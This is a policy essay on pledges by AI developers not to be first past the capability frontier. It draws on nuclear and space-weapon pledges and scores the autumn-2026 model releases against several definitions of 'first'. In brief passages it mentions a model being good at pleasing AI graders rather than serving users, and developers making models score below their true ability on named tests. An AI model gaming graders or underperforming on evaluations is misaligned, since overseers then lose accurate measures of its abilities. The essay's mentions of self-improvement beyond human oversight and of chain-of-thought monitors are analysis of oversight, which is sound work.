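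That concession matters to the old promise because it means a developer could release second-best models and still influence others. Calvin's complaints include a comment by Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled this better. Neither side has measured how much influence a company would lose by staying slightly behind. The loss probably depends on whether customers and recruits would leave for the leading company.

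Other critics doubt that companies should be setting the conditions at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it down. A leader has an interest in a rule that slows everyone down together, because it would keep its lead, and would dislike a not-first pledge, under which it would have to give that lead up. Anthropic's preference for joint limits is therefore unsurprising, though that doesn't make joint limits a bad idea.

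The companies have also accepted some restrictions and delays without waiting for their rivals, which weakens the claim that competition leaves them no choice. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access much like that of employees, whatever other companies did. In November it announced that it would wait 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve future ones, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also delayed its next model by six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial".

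OpenAI similarly paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and described this as a competitive sacrifice, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). These steps lasted days or weeks, so they are good evidence that a leading developer can sustain a short delay alone, but little evidence about whether it could sustain a delay of a year.

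Short, fixed waits are also easier to verify than promises that depend on what rivals do. An embedded evaluator can check whether a company waited 14 days, but would need information from inside a competitor to check whether the company was still in the lead.

### Common limits and Kaplan's reply

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal for common limits that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI made in November 2026. Pachocki wanted the industry to agree on an initial limit, using a measure comparable across developers, and on what developers would have to achieve before exceeding it. His example was a successor to today's monitors of "chain of thought", the written reasoning that a model produces while it works.

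Developers who accepted such a limit would remain bound until they reached the safety milestone, even if a rival ignored it and went ahead. This prevents a single careless company from freeing everyone else, but it exposes developers who comply to the disadvantage that rival clauses are meant to prevent. In a company post, Pachocki's colleagues Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, and called for shared rules under which each would know what its rivals had to do. They did not set the threshold or say exactly how a developer would pass the test.

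The proposed measure is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. It averages how badly a model predicts each token, or fragment of text, so lower is better. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's scale. He published OpenAI's figures even though they would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

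Davidmanheim objects that OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic divides each word into more tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 210. If one developer divides the passage into 300 tokens, its loss per token is 0.70. If the other divides it into 420, its loss per token is 0.50. With a limit at 0.69, the second model would be far past the limit while the first had not reached it. Developers could solve this by using the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

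Deliberate manipulation would be harder to rule out. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, so its score would understate its abilities. They still think a limit on loss would be useful, though less so than other ways of slowing development, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

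Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss curve in return for OpenAI's and offered to work on shared measures. His main concern is that AI systems could begin to improve themselves without human oversight, and he judges measures of progress by whether they would help prevent that.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it, which any complete pacing system would have to make up for. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a developer that had reached the limit could keep improving its models by spending more on that stage.

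Kaplan and Pachocki also word the condition for going beyond a limit slightly differently. Pachocki wrote that developers should wait until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reached a milestone. In Kaplan's summary, developers would apply the measure individually and wait until "their ability" reached it. If "our" means the whole field's ability, one company's breakthrough in monitoring would allow all the others to proceed, including any that had not yet adopted the new method. If each developer has to reach the milestone itself, an outsider would have to examine every company separately to know which of them could proceed.

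## Why ambiguous "first" criteria held or failed, and how AI differs

| | Israel: nuclear weapons | Soviet Union: nuclear tests, 1959–61 | Russia: weapons in space | United States: destructive anti-satellite tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Introducing" nuclear weapons | A Western resumption of testing | Placing a weapon of any kind in space | None, because the promise is unconditional |
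| Who defined it | Israel and the United States, differently | The Soviet Union, which left France's status unclear | Nobody; each state may write its own definition | The United States |
| Who could observe a breach | Anyone, if Israel openly tested or declared a weapon; only insiders, if it merely possessed one | Many countries in the atmosphere; perhaps nobody underground | Anyone can track a satellite, but few can tell what it is for | Anyone who tracks debris |
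| Who had leverage | The United States, through arms sales | Each side, by resuming its own tests | Rivals, by placing weapons of their own | Nobody in particular |
| What stopped | Open tests and declarations | Open tests by three powers for almost three years | Unclear | Destructive missile tests by the United States |
| What continued | Work on plutonium, warheads and missiles | French tests, laboratory work and preparations | Work on space weapons, and missiles on the ground | Missile development and weapons in orbit |

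A pledge can hold in two senses. The country that made it may keep repeating it without anyone establishing a breach, or may give up something it could have done. As far as outsiders can tell, Russia's pledge has held only in the first sense. Israel's has held in both, although Israel gave up little. The Soviet pledge held for two years and then publicly failed, and the American one still seems to hold.

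### Who wanted the ambiguity

Israel's wording lasted partly because the Nixon administration came to prefer it vague. Cohen and Burr report that Kissinger told two of his staff that any country with major security problems would try to get the bomb, and that the United States should not interfere. Nixon's understanding with Meir let both leaders keep their existing public policies. The United States also gave Israel some political cover at NPT review conferences.

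Russia's pledge has lasted without any such patron. The United States has objected to the missing definition for more than a decade but cannot make Russia supply one. The Soviet pledge's ambiguity about French tests, however, did nothing to prolong the testing pause. A vague pledge seems to survive when nobody is both able and willing to settle its meaning. The United States could have settled the meaning of Israel's pledge but was unwilling to do so. This explains the survival of the wording better than it explains any restraint.

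### Where the definitions overlapped

Israel and the United States disagreed about whether possessing a bomb counted as introducing it, but they agreed that testing and declaring one did. Any act that broke the pledge on Rabin's reading also broke it on Warnke's, because a state cannot test a bomb it does not possess. Nixon's request to Meir concerned testing and declaration, and the two governments could leave the question of possession unsettled as long as Israel did neither.

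The same method works poorly for Russia's pledge. Some governments define a weapon by its design, others by its capability and others by its use. They would all agree only about a satellite that was built to do harm, can do it and has done it, so they would agree only after an attack. Under the Soviet pledge, an open American or British test clearly counted, but it was unclear whether a French one did. That criterion was usable as long as France was the only other country testing.

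The Soviet Union broke its promise even though the trigger was visible, but that visibility probably delayed both sides because it made blame easy to assign. Even an explosion can be a poor marker if nobody admits to it, as with the flash over the South Atlantic in 1979.

### How many parties could end it

Israel had to satisfy one government, while the test pause involved three, and a fourth country outside it caused most of the arguments. Having few parties matters particularly for a conditional promise, because any one of them can end it for everybody. If each outsider has an independent 5 per cent chance of taking the step in a given year, the chance that nobody takes it is about 90 per cent (0.95²) with two outsiders and about 60 per cent with ten.

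The number of parties helps to explain why conditional pledges are fragile. The American promise on anti-satellite tests is unconditional, so its survival needs a different explanation.

### Limits of kind and limits of degree

*Arms and Influence* (1966), by the economist Thomas Schelling, gives a more general account of which limits hold. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes it at length. Schelling's main example is poison gas, which the armies of the Second World War did not use against each other. "No gas" needs no explanation, but "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. Enemies who cannot negotiate have to guess which limit the other side will recognise, and they are much more likely to settle on using no gas than on a particular amount. Schelling makes a similar point about nuclear weapons,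 arguing that a country that has used ten has no obvious reason to stop there rather than at eleven or twenty.

"No nuclear explosions" and "no destroyed satellites" are limits of kind in this sense. Possession becomes a matter of degree, though it looks like a limit of kind, when a state can keep a bomb in pieces and decide how many pieces to leave unassembled.

A promise not to release a model that scores above 150 is a limit of degree, and somebody will ask why the limit is not 152. Schelling's argument does not rule out such limits. He points out that armies have stopped at lines of latitude, which are arbitrary but "on everybody's map". A score could serve the same purpose if every developer accepted the same index. Pretraining loss would serve less well because developers calculate it differently. Larsen and colleagues also list an "unknown floor" among the difficulties that Pachocki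 acknowledged, so the loss scale has no obvious stopping place.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals the way a thermometer does. A one-point gain may be a large improvement at one place on the scale and a small one at another. This is a serious problem for a promise not to advance the frontier "meaningfully", because that depends on the size of the advance. It is less serious for a fixed threshold, which only requires testers to tell whether a model is above or below it. But Lewis also argues that every measure captures something related to capability rather than capability itself, so a model could be well past the intended threshold while still scoring below it.

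Schelling was writing mostly about tacit bargaining, which leaves "little room for fine print". He thought negotiators with enough time and lawyers could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. AI developers are between tacit bargaining and full negotiation. They can make their own policies as detailed as they like, but competition law may limit how far they can agree on those details with each other.

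### What they might have done anyway

Perhaps the pledgers would have behaved the same if they had promised nothing. Schelling thought this was true of gas in World War II. Every European participant had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed its use, but he argued that the protocol did not itself explain their restraint. It gave them an agreement they could keep if they chose to, and they chose to because each side feared retaliation.

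One way to test this is to compare pledgers with similar states that made no pledge, and in three such comparisons their conduct looks much the same. From January 1960 to August 1961, the Soviet Union had promised not to resume testing first and the United States had not, yet neither openly tested. Since 2022, the United States has promised not to destroy satellites with missiles, while Russia, China and India have not, and none of the four seems to have done it. The United States made no pledge about weapons in orbit and put them there, but American officials accuse Russia, which did make a pledge, of having done the same years ago.

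Israel has no close counterpart to compare it with, so the evidence is about timing. Cohen and Burr quote a State Department planner, Henry Owen, who predicted in February 1969 that Israel would probably work in secret until it was ready to decide on deployment, because it recognised the harm disclosure would do. He made this prediction seven months before Nixon met Meir. The timing, like Israel's earlier decision not to test, weakens the case for crediting the 1969 understanding, but not necessarily the case for crediting the 1963 pledge.

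The comparisons suggest that the promises themselves restrained little, though four cases cannot settle the question. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals and that scholars who draw lessons for AI often reason from a single case. A pledge can also influence others besides the party that makes it, and the Soviet promise may have restrained the United States more than the Soviet Union.

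### A frontier that moves

Israel can introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East only once, and doing so would end its pledge, whereas the AI frontier moves with each more capable model. A developer's promise not to be the first past a fixed score ends when a rival passes that score, just as the military pledges end when a rival introduces the weapon. This may happen sooner than the developer expected. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

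A developer could instead promise never to release a model more capable than the best one already released. If a rival then released a model that scored 158, the developer could release anything up to 158 but nothing higher. This promise would not expire, but the developer would have to hold back again with every generation of models. If every leading developer kept it, the best publicly released models would stop improving, which few of them would accept without an end date.

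Allowing small leads avoids that problem, but small leads can add up to a large advance. Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each may exceed the other's latest model by three points because a lead that small is not "meaningful". Eight releases would move the frontier by 24 points without either developer making a meaningful advance. That is more than the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 in the scores Lorica gives.

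A threshold that keeps moving also has little time to gain authority. Schelling quotes President Johnson's remark in 1964 that no nation had used an atomic weapon in war for nineteen years, and adds that those years of non-use helped sustain the restraint. A threshold that the industry passes within months cannot build up such a record, although a company's habit of not leading perhaps could.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in international politics, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. The article acknowledges that a breakthrough in superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage. If so, a promise about that breakthrough would resemble the nuclear pledge more closely than a promise about the next model does, provided developers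 could recognise the breakthrough before making it.

### Silence and publicity

By not saying whether it had nuclear weapons, Israel kept American tolerance and gave Arab governments less reason to respond. An AI company gains very little from a model its customers have never heard of. If Amodei is right that the leader has more influence, even a company that cares mainly about safety has a reason to be seen as the leader.

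Publicity makes going first more tempting but also hard to deny. Israel could keep its promise by its own definition because it never displayed anything that others would have to judge. A developer that releases the best model will normally advertise that. It may want to tell customers that it leads and critics that its lead is too small to count, but each group can read what it tells the other.

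Companies can also win publicity for restraint. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In a small example from November, OpenAI published its figures for pretraining loss. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thanking OpenAI and adding, "More than Anthropic did!" Anthropic published its own curve within days. Kokotajlo's remark may not have been the cause, but OpenAI's disclosure did prompt Anthropic's. It is less clear that praise could make up for the revenue a company would lose by holding back its best model.

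### Research with unreleased models

An unreleased AI model can help design its successor, unlike a bomb in storage. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. A developer could therefore keep a promise about release while its internal models pulled further ahead. The promise might even speed this up, since computers not serving customers can be used for research.

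This is why some researchers would put the limit earlier. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a stated capability are *developed*, so a promise about release alone does not count. Developers may also use a pause to prepare, as the Soviet Union did before 1961. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that laboratories waiting at a limit on pretraining could spend the time finding better ways to train models.

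It is too late for an all-or-none rule of the kind Schelling preferred, such as "no AI work on successor models", because companies already use AI for this work. Amodei's proposals for legislation include speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems build better ones without adequate human control. This is again a limit of degree, because it depends on how much self-improvement counts as "full".

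Release still matters for other dangers, because criminals can misuse a public model and competitors can train their own systems on its outputs. Lifland and colleagues expect that slower development in the United States would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and weaker algorithms to steal. Delaying release would limit only the copying, because the stronger model would still exist and someone could still steal it. According to research Hatz cites, publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, spreads the technology in a way that has no direct nuclear parallel. A release pledge would therefore do more to limit misuse and copying than the acceleration that worries Amodei.

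### What outsiders can measure

Independent testers can examine a released model within days, using the same tests for every company, but they cannot do this with a model that its developer keeps in-house. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows how much information an outside evaluator needs from the developer. Anthropic's assessment relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including the company's own tests of AI research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR also received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic provided all this voluntarily, and a company with something to hide could have refused.

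The 1963 treaty banned atmospheric nuclear tests but not underground ones. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens its warnings for AI with that year's negotiations. A pledge that covers only the release of models could leave a similar gap, because developers could keep their strongest models unreleased and use them for research.

Amodei proposes that every leading company admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has agreed to do. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks and calls admitting them the key step in verifying any commitment on pacing. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the industry. Embedded evaluators would be a far better check than the American visits to Dimona, where Israel controlled what the visitors saw. But to establish who went first, evaluators at several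 companies would have to compare dates and test results.

### The dispute over nuclear and space analogies

Researchers disagree about whether this history should guide AI policy. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and concluded that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, identifies failed approaches to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are sound reasons to study Israel's pledge, but not to expect the same wording to work for a company.

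The AI Frontiers article mainly objects to an international agency or a non-proliferation regime for AI. It argues that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and needs no scarce input comparable to enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them into China and better algorithms reduce the need for them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds the parallel between chips and nuclear material more useful, since both are countable, expensive and produced through a concentrated supply chain, but it also stresses the limits of the comparison. A not-first pledge does not require anyone to control an input, so this dispute affects it only indirectly. If chips are hard to control, more companies will be able to reach the frontier, and each of them could release the others from their promises.

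AI's many uses create a more direct difficulty. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), military and commercial competition would each drive AI development even if the other were restrained. The paper's comparison of AI with earlier arms control rests on its author's qualitative judgements, but the mechanism is plausible. A release pledge between companies would address part of the commercial race but leave armed forces free to use stronger models in secret.

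*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends using nuclear arms control as its main reference, partly on the grounds that people in AI already understand the ideas. That familiarity makes the analogy useful for explanation but is a poor reason to trust its predictions. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. A *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article (2024) finds the differences more significant than the similarities, because tens of firms and countries develop AI. It recommends learning from outer space, cyberspace and biological weapons, and concentrating on norms of responsible behaviour.

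The two space pledges partly support that advice, since the American promise about conduct has caused fewer disputes over meaning than Russia's promise about weapons. But the United States gave up little by making its promise, and a norm about what AI companies do in public would not cover the research they do in private.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) concludes that definitions are "really annoying (and critical)" for verification, and that experts should do the technical work before an agreement looks politically possible. The test ban supports the second point, since scientists had studied detection five years before their governments agreed on a treaty.

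Political conditions may matter more than technique in verification. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight at all. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust when both sides feel highly vulnerable. They suggest that willing states could go ahead without the major powers, as 111 did when they signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions. For frontier AI, a coalition without the leading developers would have much the same weakness as Russia's pledge, most of whose adherents have no launch capability.

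China is the hardest party to include. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the United States probably cannot do it alone. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The Soviet Union rejected the first American plan for international control of atomic energy for a similar reason, according to research that Hatz reviews.

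A not-first pledge has an advantage here over a freeze on each side's existing level, because it doesn't restrict a follower until the follower catches up. The leader has to wait in the meantime, but Amodei wants to slow down without sacrificing the American lead.

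## Four definitions of "first" applied to the AI releases of autumn 2026

Suppose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each published the same pledge in September 2026: "We will not be the first to release a model beyond the frontier." Five of the models they announced over the next two months might have broken it. Outsiders cannot tell which company was first to *have* such a model. If the pledge covered only models that people outside the company could use, Anthropic would have broken it with Claude Fable 5.2, and Google might have broken it by a single point with Gemini 4 Carbon.

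### Five models in six weeks

Most of the scores come from the Intelligence Index, which the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) relaunched as version 5 on 27 October. Its nine tests cover four equally weighted areas, which are knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led at first with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model has no score on the index.

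Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. The model ranked first with a score of 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google at first gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders, because it wanted feedback and time to improve the model's guardrails. Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026).

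One day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 to all users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Fable scored 65 (Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*).

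OpenAI followed in mid-November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls the company's "new frontier model for your hardest projects". It came second on the index, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which implies a score of about 62 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). By then Artificial Analysis gave Carbon 60 points and Opus 5.5 59, each one point higher than in October. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, publicly available from 18 November, came third with 61. It was Google's fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

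### Who went first?

Under each definition in the table, a developer goes first if no rival has already done the same thing with a model at least as capable. "Possession" means having the model in-house. "Outside access" means letting anyone outside the company use it. "Clear lead" means scoring more than three points above the best released rival on the Artificial Analysis index. A clear lead isn't an act, so the table shows whether the developer had one on the day it announced the model. "Yes" means the developer went first and broke the pledge.

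| Model | Possession | Outside access | General release | Clear lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics model, 6 October | Cannot be determined | No known access | No | Cannot be determined |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 28 October | Cannot be determined | Yes, by one point | No | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | Cannot be determined | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, mid-November | Cannot be determined | No | No | No |
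| Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November | Cannot be determined | No | No | No |

If "first" means first to possess, it is unclear whether any of the five models was first, much as Warnke could not apply his definition of "introduce" without seeing inside Israel's facilities. Google's staff used Carbon before its release, and Anthropic's engineers used Fable 5.2 before theirs, but neither company has said when it first had a model that good. OpenAI's mathematics model may have been stronger overall than either of them, or only better at mathematics.

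The verdicts on outside access leave out testers, whom developers let evaluate a model before its release. If testers count, Google may not have gone first with Carbon. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only twelve days after Google announced Carbon, and outside testers had probably been using Fable 5.2 for some time by then. Artificial Analysis had helped Anthropic evaluate the previous version, Fable 5.1, before its release (24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026)). Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of unreleased models, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*. Companies seldom publish when testers get access, so a pledge about "any outsider", read literally, is almost as hard to check as one about possession.

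If "first" means first to general release, Google missed being first by a day. It would have been first if it had opened Carbon to everyone on 8 November, but by 10 November the public already had Fable 5.2, which scored five points more. Google had promised a broad release "as soon as possible", and nothing suggests that it was waiting for Anthropic. But a company that had made the pledge could deliberately serve only chosen customers until a rival went first.

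Fable 5.2's lead depends on which rivals count as released. It was five points ahead of Carbon, which only selected users had on 9 November. Among models open to everyone, the best rival was GPT-6 Astra, eight points behind, since Opus 5.5 is Anthropic's own model and therefore not a rival. Both leads exceed a margin of three points, but with a margin of six, Anthropic would have broken the pledge only if Carbon did not count as released.

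### Other measures, other leaders

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points on the version of its index then in use, five fewer than Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026)). GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on Epoch AI's scores for software engineering alone (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). OpenAI had gone beyond the frontier on Epoch AI's general index but not on Artificial Analysis'.

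The index that a pledge relies on can also be revised after the pledge is made. Artificial Analysis revised its index on 4 September, the day after it published that result. At the end of the month, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, Google's previous flagship, were tied at 53 (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026)). Four weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Argon 50 on version 5. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of language models, records the date of his scores because the firm changes both the tests it uses and individual models' results.

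The widest disagreement is between two measures from Epoch AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on 17 November, tested six recent models on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index.

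If Anthropic had waited for OpenAI to release GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing Fable 5.2, Anthropic would have had almost no lead on Epoch's index, a lead of about three points on the Artificial Analysis index, and a very large lead on Epoch's own work. A pledge worded only as "beyond the frontier" would have let Anthropic, its competitors and its critics each choose the figure they preferred.

In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz suggests a possible reason for the gap. He describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at hard problems and at pleasing AI graders, but poor at working out what the user wanted. Standard tests usually state the task exactly, so they would miss much of that weakness. Hand grading is probably the better guide to how useful a model is to Epoch, but Epoch is a single research group with its own kind of work, and its tasks are weaker evidence of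 whether a model could, for instance, break into a computer network.

### Fixing the act and the measure

The pledge is easier to repair one term at a time. "Release" has to cover limited access, because otherwise a developer could sell the world's best model to chosen customers indefinitely without breaking the pledge. The wording "We will not let anyone outside the company use a model" closes that gap, but it would also rule out a cautious launch like Carbon's, which gave defenders time to find and fix security holes before attackers could use the same model. A developer could make an exception for defenders, but it would then decide for itself who qualified.

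A developer could also keep the model private and sell its output. OpenAI's manuscripts gave mathematicians the results without the model, and a company could do the same for paying clients in engineering or drug research. Adding "or run it for clients" would prevent this. A ban on publishing any output would go too far, since it would have kept the proofs from mathematicians and probably done little to slow the race.

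Testers need an exemption because someone has to evaluate the model before its release. A developer could exploit this by calling a thousand companies "testers", so the exemption should cover evaluating the model but not using it for the tester's own business. None of these changes restricts internal use, even though a company as large as Google can have more employees using a model than a small developer has customers.

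Naming an index stops the developer from later choosing whichever test suits it. The index also has to cover enough fields. None of the nine tests in version 5 is devoted to mathematics, so a model that solved famous open problems might gain few points. GPT-6.2 Astra also leads Fable 5.2 by 79 to 75 on an early robotics test that Artificial Analysis leaves out of the index. A developer could pass its rivals in either field without breaking the pledge. Separate limits for mathematics, robotics and other fields would help, but nearly every field would then have some company in the lead. When version 5 appeared, six different models held the top scores on its nine tests.

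The pledge also has to specify the effort setting at which a model is measured. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, where each task costs about ten times as much. A developer could release a model with a low maximum setting and raise it later without calling this a new release. The pledge should therefore use the highest setting on offer and treat any higher setting added later as a new model. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to models that cost less to run. Fable 5.2's result cost $26.54 per task, against $6.44 for Neon's, and few customers will pay for the setting that produced Fable's score.

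Safeguards create a similar problem. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.2 with a "default fallback", which presumably passes blocked requests to another model. Mythos 5.2 may do better on such requests, but only approved organisations can use it. If Anthropic used Fable's score for both models, it could give those organisations abilities that the index had not measured. Scoring the least restricted version released to any outside organisation would prevent this. The testers would then need access to the most dangerous version of the model, and the developer would have to keep it secure while they tested it.

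Finally, the pledge has to specify which version of the index applies. A fixed version gives everyone the same target, but it becomes useless once the best models all approach full marks. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a well-known science test in September for this reason, having held back changes during earlier launches to keep the index stable. A pledge that refers to the current version stays useful for longer, but it lets the firm change the limit without asking anyone. The firm's new Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale, may suit a long-lived pledge better.

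### Fixing the margin, the rivals and the judge

A three-point margin avoids disputes over tiny leads like Carbon's. It also permits small advances, which can add up when developers take turns. A one-point margin would permit smaller advances, but a slightly better result on one test could then decide whether a company had kept its pledge.

The pledge should compare a new model only with other companies' models. If the developer's own models counted, it could release one three points above its rivals and then another three points above that. The comparison should also exclude models the pledger has licensed to others, because a friendly start-up could otherwise release one and free the pledger from its commitment. A published list of competitors prevents both, provided each competitor developed its own model. But if a company missing from the list took the lead, the pledger would have to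 stay behind it until somebody updated the list.

It would also help to set a higher bar for a rival's release than for the pledger's own. Under this draft, a developer breaks the pledge by letting a few outsiders use a model, but is freed from it only when a rival makes a general release. Otherwise Google could have freed the whole industry on 28 October by giving Carbon to a few security teams. The drawback is that a rival could serve its best customers for months under limited access while the pledger had to wait. Developers with large corporate customers to lose will dislike this term most.

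Artificial Analysis is an obvious choice of judge because it already tests all these models on the same scale, but it has worked for or with the companies it would be judging. It did an early evaluation of Fable 5.1 and recently launched a test of knowledge work with Google DeepMind. These connections do not show bias, and any judge would need access to unreleased models to rule in time, but the firm should have to disclose who pays it. The firm also acknowledges that its index has limitations and may not suit every purpose.

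A second judge would reduce the dependence on one firm, but the pledge would need a rule for when the two disagree, as Artificial Analysis and Epoch did about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could have released that model in September if the pledge applied only when both judges found a lead, but not if one judge finding a lead of any size was enough. A panel that graded real work by hand could catch differences that automatic tests miss, but it would be slower, and companies would argue about its choice of tasks.

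### Giving notice, and the pledge as redrafted

A developer may privately decide that a rival has freed it from its pledge, and outsiders then cannot tell whether the pledge has lapsed or been broken. Some outsiders had this difficulty with the pledge Anthropic's leaders reportedly made in private. The redraft therefore requires the developer to give fourteen days' public notice, naming the rival's model and giving both models' scores. Competitors would learn from the notice roughly when the new model was coming and how good it was. The frontier could also move again within those two weeks, given that Google released four models in seven weeks.

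With these choices, the pledge reads:

> We will not let anyone outside the company use a model, or run it for clients, if it scores more than three points above the best model that a company on our published list has developed and released to everyone. Before release, Artificial Analysis will score the least restricted version we offer on the current Intelligence Index, at the highest effort setting. Testers may use the model only to evaluate it. If a rival's release allows us to proceed, we will name the rival's model and publish both scores fourteen days before proceeding.

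Carbon would have been within the limit on 28 October, because it was only one point above Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 would have exceeded the limit on 9 November, and would still have exceeded it, by then with a five-point lead, after Carbon's general release the next day. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reduced the gap to about three points, so Anthropic could have given notice and released Fable around 1 December.

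If all three companies had kept this pledge, it would therefore have delayed one model by about three weeks. Every other release could have gone ahead on its actual date, and by early December the public would have had the same models as it actually did. The leading score would still have risen from 59 to 65, in steps of one, two and three points. With a two-point margin, Anthropic would have had to wait for a rival to reach 63, and no rival model in the table did.

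Even this calculation depends on rounding. If GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61.6 and Fable 5.2 scored 65.4, the published scores would be 62 and 65, but the exact gap would be 3.8 points rather than 3, and Anthropic would have had to keep waiting. The pledge would need to specify whether it uses published or exact scores.

### Why a drafter might leave some terms open

A developer that knows the exact limit can build up to it. If the margin is three points, it can aim for a lead of 2.9, or make the model score below its true ability on the named tests. A promise not to go ahead "in any way that matters" sets a less exact limit. The developer's leaders would have to consider how critics, customers and governments might judge a release, and cautious leaders would probably stay well within what they thought the promise allowed.

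Exact terms also go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis revised its index at least four times in the ten months after January 2026. A company that had fixed the tests in January would have measured the autumn models partly by tests that no longer distinguished between them. About 60 per cent of version 5 also relies on questions or answers that have to stay private, because developers could otherwise train their models on them.

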